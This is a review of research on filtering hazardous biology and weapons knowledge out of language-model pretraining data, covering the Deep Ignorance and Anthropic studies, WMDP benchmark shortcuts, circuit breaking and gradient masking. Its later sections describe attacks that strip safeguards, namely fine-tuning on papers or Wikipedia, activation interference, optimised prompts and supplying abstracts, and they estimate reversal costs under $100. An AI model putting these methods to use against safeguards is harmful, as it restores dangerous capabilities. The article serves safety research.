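# Measured effects of pretraining data filtering on hazardous knowledge in language models

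## What is removed from the training data, and how is the effect measured?

Pretraining data filtering aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a language model by deleting the text that contains it before training starts. Developers score the documents in the training corpus for hazardous content, discard those that score too high, and train the model on the rest. They usually target subjects related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because a capable model might help people with only basic scientific training make them.

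Two studies from August 2025 measured how this filtering affects a model. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment at the AI company Anthropic that covered all four kinds of weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) covered only biology and came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

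A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. The model processes the corpus as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The model can predict the text of a virology paper well only if its weights encode some virology. Many developers end pretraining with annealing, a short stage that uses higher-quality and more specialised text.

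Developers apply most safeguards after pretraining. They train the model to refuse certain requests, or apply "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject. Good evidence suggests that these methods tend to hide knowledge rather than remove it from the weights. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) simulated an attacker who has some of the supposedly removed facts and fine-tunes the model on them (fine-tuning is extra training on a small, chosen dataset). They then tested the model on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning, so most of those facts were still in the weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one way this can happen, in which unlearning produces neurons that stop the model from showing knowledge it still has. *Model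 Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-training left the places where a model stores facts largely unchanged. The weakness may lie in current techniques more than in unlearning itself. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) blame methods that target overly general representations, and report that a more selective method reduces accuracy after an attack over thirty times as much as the best rival.

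Hidden knowledge matters most in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor requests and block answers. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and any user with modest equipment can fine-tune the refusals away. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer were consistently enough to undo existing safeguards. If filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, removing the refusals does not expose it. However, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) noted in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the test both studies use, that adversaries could put the filtered information back by fine-tuning.

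### Choosing the documents to remove

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three obstacles to filtering at scale: cost, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. Reducing one can worsen another. A large language model judges documents well but costs too much to run over a whole corpus, and cheaper methods make more mistakes.

Anthropic's researchers listed six candidate methods for scoring a document, under five headings. The first gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a written "constitution" describing harmful CBRN content and asked it to flag violations. Another fine-tuned a far smaller model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. The "holdout loss" method compares an ordinary model with one specialised on harmful CBRN text, either by fine-tuning or by examples in its prompt. If the specialised model predicts a document much better, the document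 probably resembles the harmful material. The two methods that needed the least compute were FastText, a simple classifier that works from word pairs, and a string search that measures how densely a document mentions entries on a list of worrying names.

To compare the methods the team needed documents with known labels, and it had none. It therefore generated them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, which served as the harmless documents, and a version of the model without refusal training answered questions from WMDP, which served as the harmful ones. The yardstick was the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

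F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and a poor value on either quantity lowers the score. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The test excluded the name search because its list covers only some harms. Running Sonnet on the entire corpus was too expensive, so the team chose the small model.

Those scores may not show how well the filters work on real web pages. Chen and colleagues also pretrained models on data from two combined filters. Adding the list of names to the small classifier brought no consistent gain. The prompted classifier had scored highest on the synthetic documents, but adding it as a second check produced a model that did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.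 If so, the 0.94 score measures performance on tidy generated answers and is weak evidence of performance on the corpus. The team also read samples of what the filter flagged and found the right kind of material, which suggests good precision but doesn't show what the filter missed.

The last step removes every document whose harmfulness score is above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text, but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. The main result uses a threshold of 0.939.

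The *Deep Ignorance* team used papers that Li and colleagues had already collected, 24,453 on hazard-related biology, including those the test questions were based on, and 66,360 on general biology. The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, searched 15,231 of the hazard-related papers for scientific terms unlikely to appear in general text, then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers kept the 6,178 terms for which the hazard-related papers supplied at least 40% of the occurrences. Checking a document against the list is a plain text search that needs no specialised chips, and about nine in ten documents pass immediately.

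A document with two or more listed terms goes to the second stage, a classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text. Its training set contained 198,184 documents. The labelled papers were all scientific articles, but hazardous knowledge can appear in other kinds of text, so the team used a language model to rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles, and added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above 0.0105, a very low threshold on a scale from 0 to 1.

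That bar was deliberately set to delete too much rather than miss anything, and the blocklist was designed the same way. Its recall is about 98%, but its precision is 58% on the labelled papers and 44% when the test includes web pages, giving F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.61. Precision is probably much lower on web text alone. According to counts in the appendix of *Deep Ignorance*, Llama reviewed roughly 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had caught and labelled about 8,500 of them (11%) as containing hazard-related knowledge. Llama's labels are fallible and the sample may be untypical, but the blocklist on its own evidently discards several harmless pages for each relevant one.

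The classifier helps only partly. A random sample of the documents that both stages removed includes a news item about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite the 44% precision as an example of a general dilemma. Labels accurate enough to separate harmful from useful text are expensive at the scale of a pretraining corpus, so a developer with cheaper labels must either leave some dangerous content in or remove useful data. One response is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) do in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

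Filtering took little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that one full training run takes 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to the whole corpus took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of that. The filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

### Models that differ only in their data

Anthropic pretrained its models from scratch in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, to isolate the filter's effect on knowledge. Filtering removes documents, so the team drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool to give both datasets the same number of examples. Chen and colleagues describe the size of the model behind their main result only as "medium" and do not report what share of documents the filter removed. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the experiment or judge how drastic the filtering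 was.

The *Deep Ignorance* models are public and fully specified. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia, an earlier family of research models from EleutherAI. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of English web text, from about 410 million documents, and then on 50 billion tokens in annealing. Half of the annealing text was new web pages, about 30% was academic and encyclopaedic material, and the remaining 20% was instructions and questions with answers. The researchers included more science than usual so that the unfiltered model would score high enough on the biology test for a drop to be visible. The filtered models repeated a small part of their smaller corpora to reach the same token count. According to EleutherAI's plain-language summary, *Deep Ignorance*, every setting apart from the data was identical, so differences between the models can be attributed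 to the filtering.

The two main filtered models, called the strong filter and the weak filter, differ only in annealing, the last eleventh of training. In pretraining, both use a blocklist alone, which removes 8.42% of documents. The strong filter also uses the blocklist alone in annealing, where it removes 9.36% of documents. The weak filter adds a classifier in annealing to keep harmless documents, and this clears nearly half of those the blocklist flagged, so 4.96% are removed. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the proportion of scientific text roughly level. The models' names can therefore mislead, because comparing the two shows little about how a milder filter would perform throughout training.

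The team deliberately kept these models modest, stopping once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard biology test and spending the rest of its budget on filtered versions. According to *deep ignorance unfiltered*, EleutherAI's information page for the unfiltered model, the full suite has 18 models, made up of that baseline and 17 others with filtered data or some other safeguard. One of these safeguards is circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

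### Testing for missing knowledge

Both studies measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology (WMDP-Bio), 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. WMDP has no radiological or nuclear questions, so it can't measure whether Anthropic's filter worked on two of the four subjects it targeted.

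WMDP tests proxy knowledge, which is fairly harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind, because a public exam on how to build weapons would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues looked for questions whose content is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of what they wanted to keep from a model. They argue that a model without this proxy knowledge very likely lacks the dangerous knowledge too. But a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The results in *Deep Ignorance* have a further limit because the filter's target was derived from a collection that includes the source papers of the test questions, so the test shows how well filtering removes a subject that the developer has already specified in detail.

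Some of the questions can also be answered from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also gave three other language models the options without the questions, and all three got more than half right. One of these models had a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP appeared, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Such shortcuts make a filter's effect harder to measure, because a model with no relevant knowledge of biology could still score above chance.

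The team built two corrected versions of the test. The robust subset drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the options alone, and keeps 868. Three independent random guessers would all choose the right answer on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions, so almost all of the 405 contain some clue to the answer. The unfiltered model scores 73% on the discarded questions and 43% on the rest.

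Some of the 405 discarded questions may have been fair tests of knowledge. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) used two general benchmarks to test models that reason in writing before they answer. When these models answered correctly from the options alone, they had usually worked out the missing question (in 83% of cases on one benchmark and 77% on the other), which takes knowledge of the subject.

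The other version is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, which never shows the model a list of options. The researchers present each question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and measure the probability the model assigns to that answer. They correct for length, since longer answers would otherwise tend to get lower probabilities, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. At least 208 of the shortcut questions remain in the cloze set, though a model can no longer compare the options side by side. The format is hard even for better-trained models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72% on the full WMDP-Bio but 46% on the cloze version, and the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model scores 36% on the cloze version, eleven points above chance.

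A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed many of the multiple-choice exercises in the training data, leaving the model with little practice in the format. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice items that they had screened with the blocklist. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

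Chen and colleagues describe no correction for shortcuts. They express their results as a relative score, which removes the part of a mark that random guessing would earn:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

With four options, chance is 25%. A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. The 33% reduction that Anthropic reports is 1 minus this score. Prose and computer code have no options to guess from, so the team used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The score there is 2 minus the filtered model's perplexity divided by the unfiltered model's, so 1 again means no change.

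The ratio makes tests of different difficulty comparable, but it doesn't show how much the unfiltered model knew. A fall from 75% to 50% and a fall from 35% to 30% both give a relative score of 0.5. A one-point error in the filtered model's accuracy changes the score by 0.02 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second.

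## How much hazardous knowledge is lost, and what else is lost with it?

Filtering lowered hazardous-knowledge scores in both studies, though the drop in Anthropic's experiment was small in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% (±0.4) to 30.8% (±0.4). Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model was 5.8 points above. The reported 33% reduction is the 2.9-point drop divided by 8.7.

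The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose. If a model either answers from knowledge or guesses at random, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% corresponds to answering about 12% of the questions from knowledge, and the filtered model's 30.8% to about 8%. The 33% reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41% if each score can lie anywhere within its margin of error. It also depends on the filter, since adding the prompted classifier as a second check removed the benefit altogether.

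The first row of the table shows Anthropic's result, and the other rows show results from O'Brien and colleagues. Their baseline model had more hazardous knowledge than Anthropic's, and their filters removed more of it.

| Filter and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Fall in points | Fall in above-chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filter, WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | 33% |
| Strong filter, robust questions | 42.97% | 35.37% | 7.6 | 42% |
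| Weak filter, robust questions | 42.97% | 33.99% | 9.0 | 50% |
| Strong filter, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 11.9 | all of it |
| Weak filter, cloze | 36.34% | 26.77% | 9.6 | 84% |

The gap between the strong and weak filters probably means little. With 868 robust questions, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on each score, and the order of the two filters changes with the questions used. On the full WMDP-Bio, the strong filter gave the lower score (39.91% against 41.16%). A third model, trained throughout with the milder two-stage filter, scored 35.25% on the robust questions and 25.74% on the cloze test. These scores are close to those of the other two models, so using the blocklist on its own, which removes more documents, seems to add little protection.

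### Why the two test formats disagree

The filters removed nearly all the knowledge measurable with the cloze test, but only about half of what the robust multiple-choice questions measured. One likely reason is that the robust questions still contain clues, since a question was removed only if all three screening models guessed the answer from its options.

The filtered models' remaining lead over chance could come entirely from clues in the answer options, based on a rough calculation from the published totals. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.67% of the 1,273 questions right, or about 696, when shown only the options. Subtracting the 405 discarded questions leaves 291 right out of 868, or 34%. The filtered models scored 34% and 35% when shown the questions as well. However, Llama is ten times their size and probably better at using clues in the options.

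An experiment with false information also suggests that these scores partly measure something other than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazard-related papers with incorrect facts, then added the results to the annealing data, hoping to further suppress knowledge of the subject. The false text often raised the filtered models' scores, even though it shouldn't teach correct answers. They suspect that training on text resembling biology papers made the models better at exploiting patterns in the tests.

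The cloze test, by contrast, may overstate the loss because it gives little credit for partial knowledge. A student who can't recall the name of a virus may still recognise it in a list or rule out the alternatives. A score at chance therefore doesn't prove that no knowledge is left. The real loss probably lies between the two results.

The scores alone don't show a clear advantage for filtering over post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, reduced multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, while filtering reduced cloze scores slightly more. The case for filtering over circuit breaking therefore depends mostly on how long the knowledge stays lost when someone tampers with the model.

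### The cost in general ability

O'Brien and colleagues checked general ability with four standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA tests everyday physical common sense. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it must pick the most plausible continuation of a scene.

| Model | MMLU | Average of four tests |
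|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 44.82% | 57.88% |

The four-test average is poor evidence that filtering helps, and the weak filter could equally have caused a small loss. The weak filter raised the average by 1.8 points, but almost all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, where the score rose from 47.08% to 54.05%. LAMBADA results are unstable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.87% on it, with no explanation for the difference. Using that second set of scores for both models shrinks the weak filter's advantage on the average to 0.5 points.

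MMLU scores vary less, and the strong filter lowered them by 1.7 points. Another model that also used the blocklist alone in annealing ended at 43.16%, so the loss is probably real. The strong filter removed about 9% of the above-chance score on MMLU, compared with 42% on the robust questions about hazardous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) summarises recent studies as finding no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. That is a fair summary for the weak filter, but it slightly understates the effect of the strong one.

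Harmless biology is a harder test of filtering because it is the knowledge most likely to be lost with the hazardous kind. O'Brien and colleagues scored their models separately on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. They show these scores only in a chart, and they claim no apparent net loss from filtering only for subjects other than biology.

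Chen and colleagues addressed the same concern with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. An overly aggressive filter lowered scores most on these questions, so they used them to choose between filters. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant drop in natural science, prose, code or MMLU as a whole. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, probably by chance, since a filter aimed at weapons text has no obvious reason to cause either. The team published only relative scores for these subjects, so it is unclear whether the model knew enough chemistry and biology to lose much.

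### From test scores to danger

A low WMDP score is evidence of safety only if the test represents the hazard well, and in both studies the filter and the test share material. O'Brien and colleagues also made a new test of 1,000 questions, but it has the same weakness because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions from abstracts in the collection used to build their filter. Anthropic's researchers used WMDP questions both to compare classifiers and to measure the result of filtering.

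In principle, a filter could remove exactly the facts on the test, miss equally dangerous ones, and still appear to work perfectly. Neither team reports building the filter from some hazardous topics and testing the model on others, which would be a fairer check.

The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist is broad enough to make that worst case unlikely. A random sample of its terms includes memory B cells, microcephaly, herpes simplex virus type 1 and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme that laboratories use routinely. Discarding documents that contain two such terms removes far more than the tested facts.

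Knowing facts is also different from being able to use them. O'Brien and colleagues note that biological misuse may require other abilities, such as interpreting images and operating software tools, which WMDP-Bio doesn't test. Their models handle only text and weren't trained as assistants. A model can also get missing facts from outside, and the filtered models did well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Neither team measured whether people would get less far with a dangerous task using a filtered model than using an unfiltered one.

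### Can a filter spare useful science?

The main objection to filtering is that no filter can be precise enough. If a filter removes only text that is directly about weapons, a capable model may work out much of the missing knowledge from the related virology and chemistry left in the data. A broader filter removes that science too, including knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work on data cleaning which found that unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can also discard good text.

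O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters discard a lot of harmless text, and that this may affect a model in ways standard tests miss. They think better classifiers can solve this engineering problem, and their results provide some support for that view. Adding the classifier in annealing avoided nearly all of the MMLU loss, while the score on the robust questions stayed just as low.

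The team also trained a model with a far more selective filter, which removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. The paper gives no scores for this model, but the team released it, so a much stronger test of the objection is already possible. The objection would be much weaker if this model had nearly as little hazardous knowledge as the other filtered models.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could filter the pretraining data and then give trusted users, such as biologists, a version connected to a database of the missing knowledge. This would rely on the model's ability to work from supplied text, an ability that makes filtering less effective as a safeguard in open-weight models.

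Shilov and colleagues developed an alternative that depends less on accurate labels. Their method, selective gradient masking, keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small group of parameters, which the developer later deletes. It works as follows:

1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain, the subject the model is meant not to know.
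2. For a document labelled as belonging to that domain, training calculates the usual adjustments to every parameter (the gradients) but applies only those for the reserved part.
3. For a document that clearly belongs to another subject, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
4. Documents with uncertain labels train the whole model in the normal way.
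5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes because unlabelled hazardous text still mostly changes the reserved parameters, which already specialise in the subject. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of Spanish.

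The next experiment compared gradient masking with two data filters as ways to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on English Wikipedia. One filter dropped articles labelled as biology, and the stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on other subjects, gradient masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. It needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

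The Wikipedia experiment also supports part of the precision objection. Removing only the biology articles made the model somewhat worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics than one trained on unfiltered data. But the experiment was a proof of concept with a 254-million-parameter model, too small for a meaningful WMDP score. Biology also made up 3.7% of the training text, probably a larger share than weapons-related material has in a real corpus.

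### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering toxic text has had less encouraging results. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that heavy toxicity filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. Two studies from 2025 found that such filtering can make a model harder to keep safe.

In the first study, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text for harmfulness and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuned it on harmless school mathematics problems, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate was 38.8% for the model trained on unfiltered text and 43.8% for the model trained only on the safest text. It fell below 38.8% only when the researchers added new material. Harmful passages rewritten in an educational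 style brought it to 33.6%, examples of refusals to 25.1%, and texts explaining why certain behaviour is wrong to 20.0%.

The second study, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pretrained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. A model trained on 10% toxic text scored 50 out of 100 for toxicity on one test, compared with 41 for a model trained only on clean text. The researchers then steered the models, shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Under mild steering, the model trained on toxic text scored 16 and the clean one 36, with almost no difference in general language ability. They argue that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it without disturbing much else.

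These findings seem to conflict with the biology results. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering suppresses precise knowledge but not behavioural tendencies. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them is unlikely to produce it. Rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any text. When O'Brien's team tested two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the filtered one was considerably easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers.

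The hypothesis is plausible, but the studies behind it are hard to compare because they differ in model size, training data and the kind of text removed. They also measured different outcomes. Maini and colleagues measured whether a model complied with a request, while WMDP measures whether it answers questions correctly. A filtered model could comply with a request for help with a weapon but give useless instructions, which would count as a failure on the first measure and a success on the second. A direct test would apply both kinds of filter to the same model and measure both outcomes.

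*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic, stating that work on pretraining data can guard against harmful tendencies as well as harmful capabilities. The two positions are compatible because work on pretraining data includes adding and rewriting text, and those additions produced the improvement in *Safety Pretraining*.

In a 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, but filtering for simple tendencies or niche scientific topics does not. They add that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and that developers publish too little about their filters to explain why results differ. Bengio, Clare and colleagues also write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge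 than for narrower behaviours.

A narrower filter may not answer the objection that filtering is imprecise, because the reviewers find filtering least effective on narrow scientific targets. Computer security may be even harder to filter, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

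## How well does the loss of knowledge withstand fine-tuning?

Of the two 2025 studies, only *Deep Ignorance* tested this, and only for biology. Chen and colleagues left it to future work to find out how much of the knowledge missing from Anthropic's filtered models an attacker could recover through fine-tuning or by supplying information in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after an attack, which is a fairly modest standard. They use "tamper robustness" for the ability to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, and they don't expect filtering to achieve that. They hope resistance is enough against people who have little suitable data.

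### Circuit breaking, the rival safeguard

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking because circuit breaking had resisted tampering best in earlier benchmarking. Circuit breaking trains a finished model on two sets of documents to change its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. For harmless documents, the training keeps the activations close to their original values. For hazardous ones, it pushes them at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use the information they carried. If this works, the model behaves normally on most subjects and fails on the hazardous one.

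Because an attacker might still find a way to push the activations back, the team also tested a variant that adds latent adversarial training. During training, an automated adversary disturbs the activations to bring back the unwanted answers, and the model learns to withstand the disturbance. The two versions performed about equally well overall, though the variant tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

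If circuit breaking only hides knowledge, as other post-training methods tend to, a little further training should restore it, whereas a model pretrained on filtered data should have to learn the subject almost from the beginning.

### Fine-tuning on biology papers

The main attack fine-tuned each model on the hazard-related papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. This text favoured the attacker because it included the papers the test questions were based on. The attack lasted up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) and used about 305 million tokens. The team ran it four times on each model.

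Every model's score rose during fine-tuning. The circuit-broken model soon returned to the unfiltered model's level, while the filtered models were still noticeably below it at the end. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering resists fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards do.

It is harder to say how much of the original gap survived, because O'Brien and colleagues plot the later scores without giving final values. Before the attack, the unfiltered model scored 36% on the cloze test and the two main filtered models scored 24% and 27%. The charts' accuracy scales are labelled up to 50%, so even the unfiltered model apparently didn't score far above that after the attack.

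The unfiltered model also improved, so a filtered model could stay below it and still exceed the unfiltered model's starting score. By the team's standard, this would count as resistance, even though the attacker would have recovered all the knowledge lost to filtering. Final scores for each model would show whether this happened.

O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that fine-tuned language models to recover hazardous biology knowledge. The longest run was 3,000 steps, far short of 10,000, and four of the studies never went beyond 20. These counts are only roughly comparable, because the studies used different models and different amounts of text per step. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that better attacks than their own probably exist, so the results show the least that an attacker could achieve.

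The same researchers fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model from *Safety Pretraining* to comply with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. This fits the researchers' distinction between knowledge and tendencies, though these models were much smaller than the researchers' own models.

### Fine-tuning on harmless text

An attack that used no hazardous text provides the clearest evidence that filtering and circuit breaking work differently. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles for about as long as in the main attack. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the model's biology scores recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

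The biology knowledge that the circuit-broken model recovered after training on the Wikipedia articles must already have been in its weights, because the filtered models trained on the same articles and learned none of it. Deeb and Roger found much the same with unlearning.

Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents, and if circuit breaking is the only safeguard, they could remove it without noticing. Filtering avoids this problem and also protects against an attacker who can fine-tune a model but has no hazardous text to train it on.

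### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Circuit breaking did better than filtering against some attacks that involve no fine-tuning. When the prompt included example questions and answers, the filtered models gave fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model but more than the circuit-broken ones. Filtering did better on average against prompts containing text that a computer search had optimised to draw out correct answers.

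A third attack interfered directly with the models' activations. It was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions, where they held up worse than models trained with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, but they held up better than those models on the cloze test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which seems plausible because real biology knowledge should have helped on both tests.

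Filtering and circuit breaking together were stronger than either alone against example questions and interference with the activations, and did about as well as filtering alone on the other tests. Under fine-tuning on biology papers, circuit breaking may have added a little resistance, but most of the protection came from filtering.

### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that a user or a search tool puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues measured this with their 1,000 questions based on paper abstracts. The closed-book prompts contained only the question and the options, and the open-book prompts added the abstract, which contained the answer.

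The filtered models scored near chance on the closed-book version and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book one, which supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap remained because a model does best when it can combine a text with its own knowledge. The circuit-broken models did much worse on the open-book version, whether or not their training data had been filtered. Circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous biology from any source, so it also limits a model's use of information in the prompt, which filtering does not.

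However, no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning together with the open-book test. The other results suggest that this is because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, leaving a filtered model that can read the abstract. The attacker then only has to restore the model's ability to process the subject, without teaching it much biology.

The open-book test was easy for the models. The researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand, and the models were always given the right abstract. A real search also returns irrelevant and contradictory pages, and a real project requires combining many sources. A filtered model might fall further behind on such work. The test shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact, but it does not show that a filtered model with a search tool is as dangerous as an unfiltered one.

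O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that this weakness is not too worrying, because anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. O'Brien, the study's lead author, has since changed his mind. In a LessWrong comment in autumn 2026, he wrote that he had relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025. He noted that he can program but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock (O'Brien, 2026). By the same reasoning, a model could help someone who already has the relevant documents by doing the work of applying them.

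### An attempt to teach false biology

O'Brien and colleagues added the false biology papers during annealing partly to make filtered models more resistant to fine-tuning. Researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. O'Brien's team tried two versions of the papers. One contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced so much of the real content with school-level facts about cells that the text was close to nonsense.

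Neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. The models seemed to relearn the biology slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but only on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers gave the model nothing consistent to learn, because the rewriting model had altered each one separately and their invented facts could contradict each other. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of writing the papers than against the general idea of training on false ones.

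### What would it cost to reverse the filter?

The resistance is large compared with that of other safeguards but small in absolute terms. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion on which each model originally trained. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more, and the extra computing costs little.

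*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. The estimate draws on *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours of computing on two Nvidia H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs, so one of the more demanding runs would take close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. They are probably right, because the training speed that O'Brien and colleagues report elsewhere implies just under nine hours for a run of this size. If the 17 hours were for a single run, the cost would still be only about $170.

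The weaker part of the estimate is the assumption that the full run reverses the filter's effect. Maiwald and colleagues say that recovering the lost performance takes the 10,000 steps, but the original team reported that the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. A complete recovery might need more training or more text, though at these prices even ten times as much computing would cost about $500.

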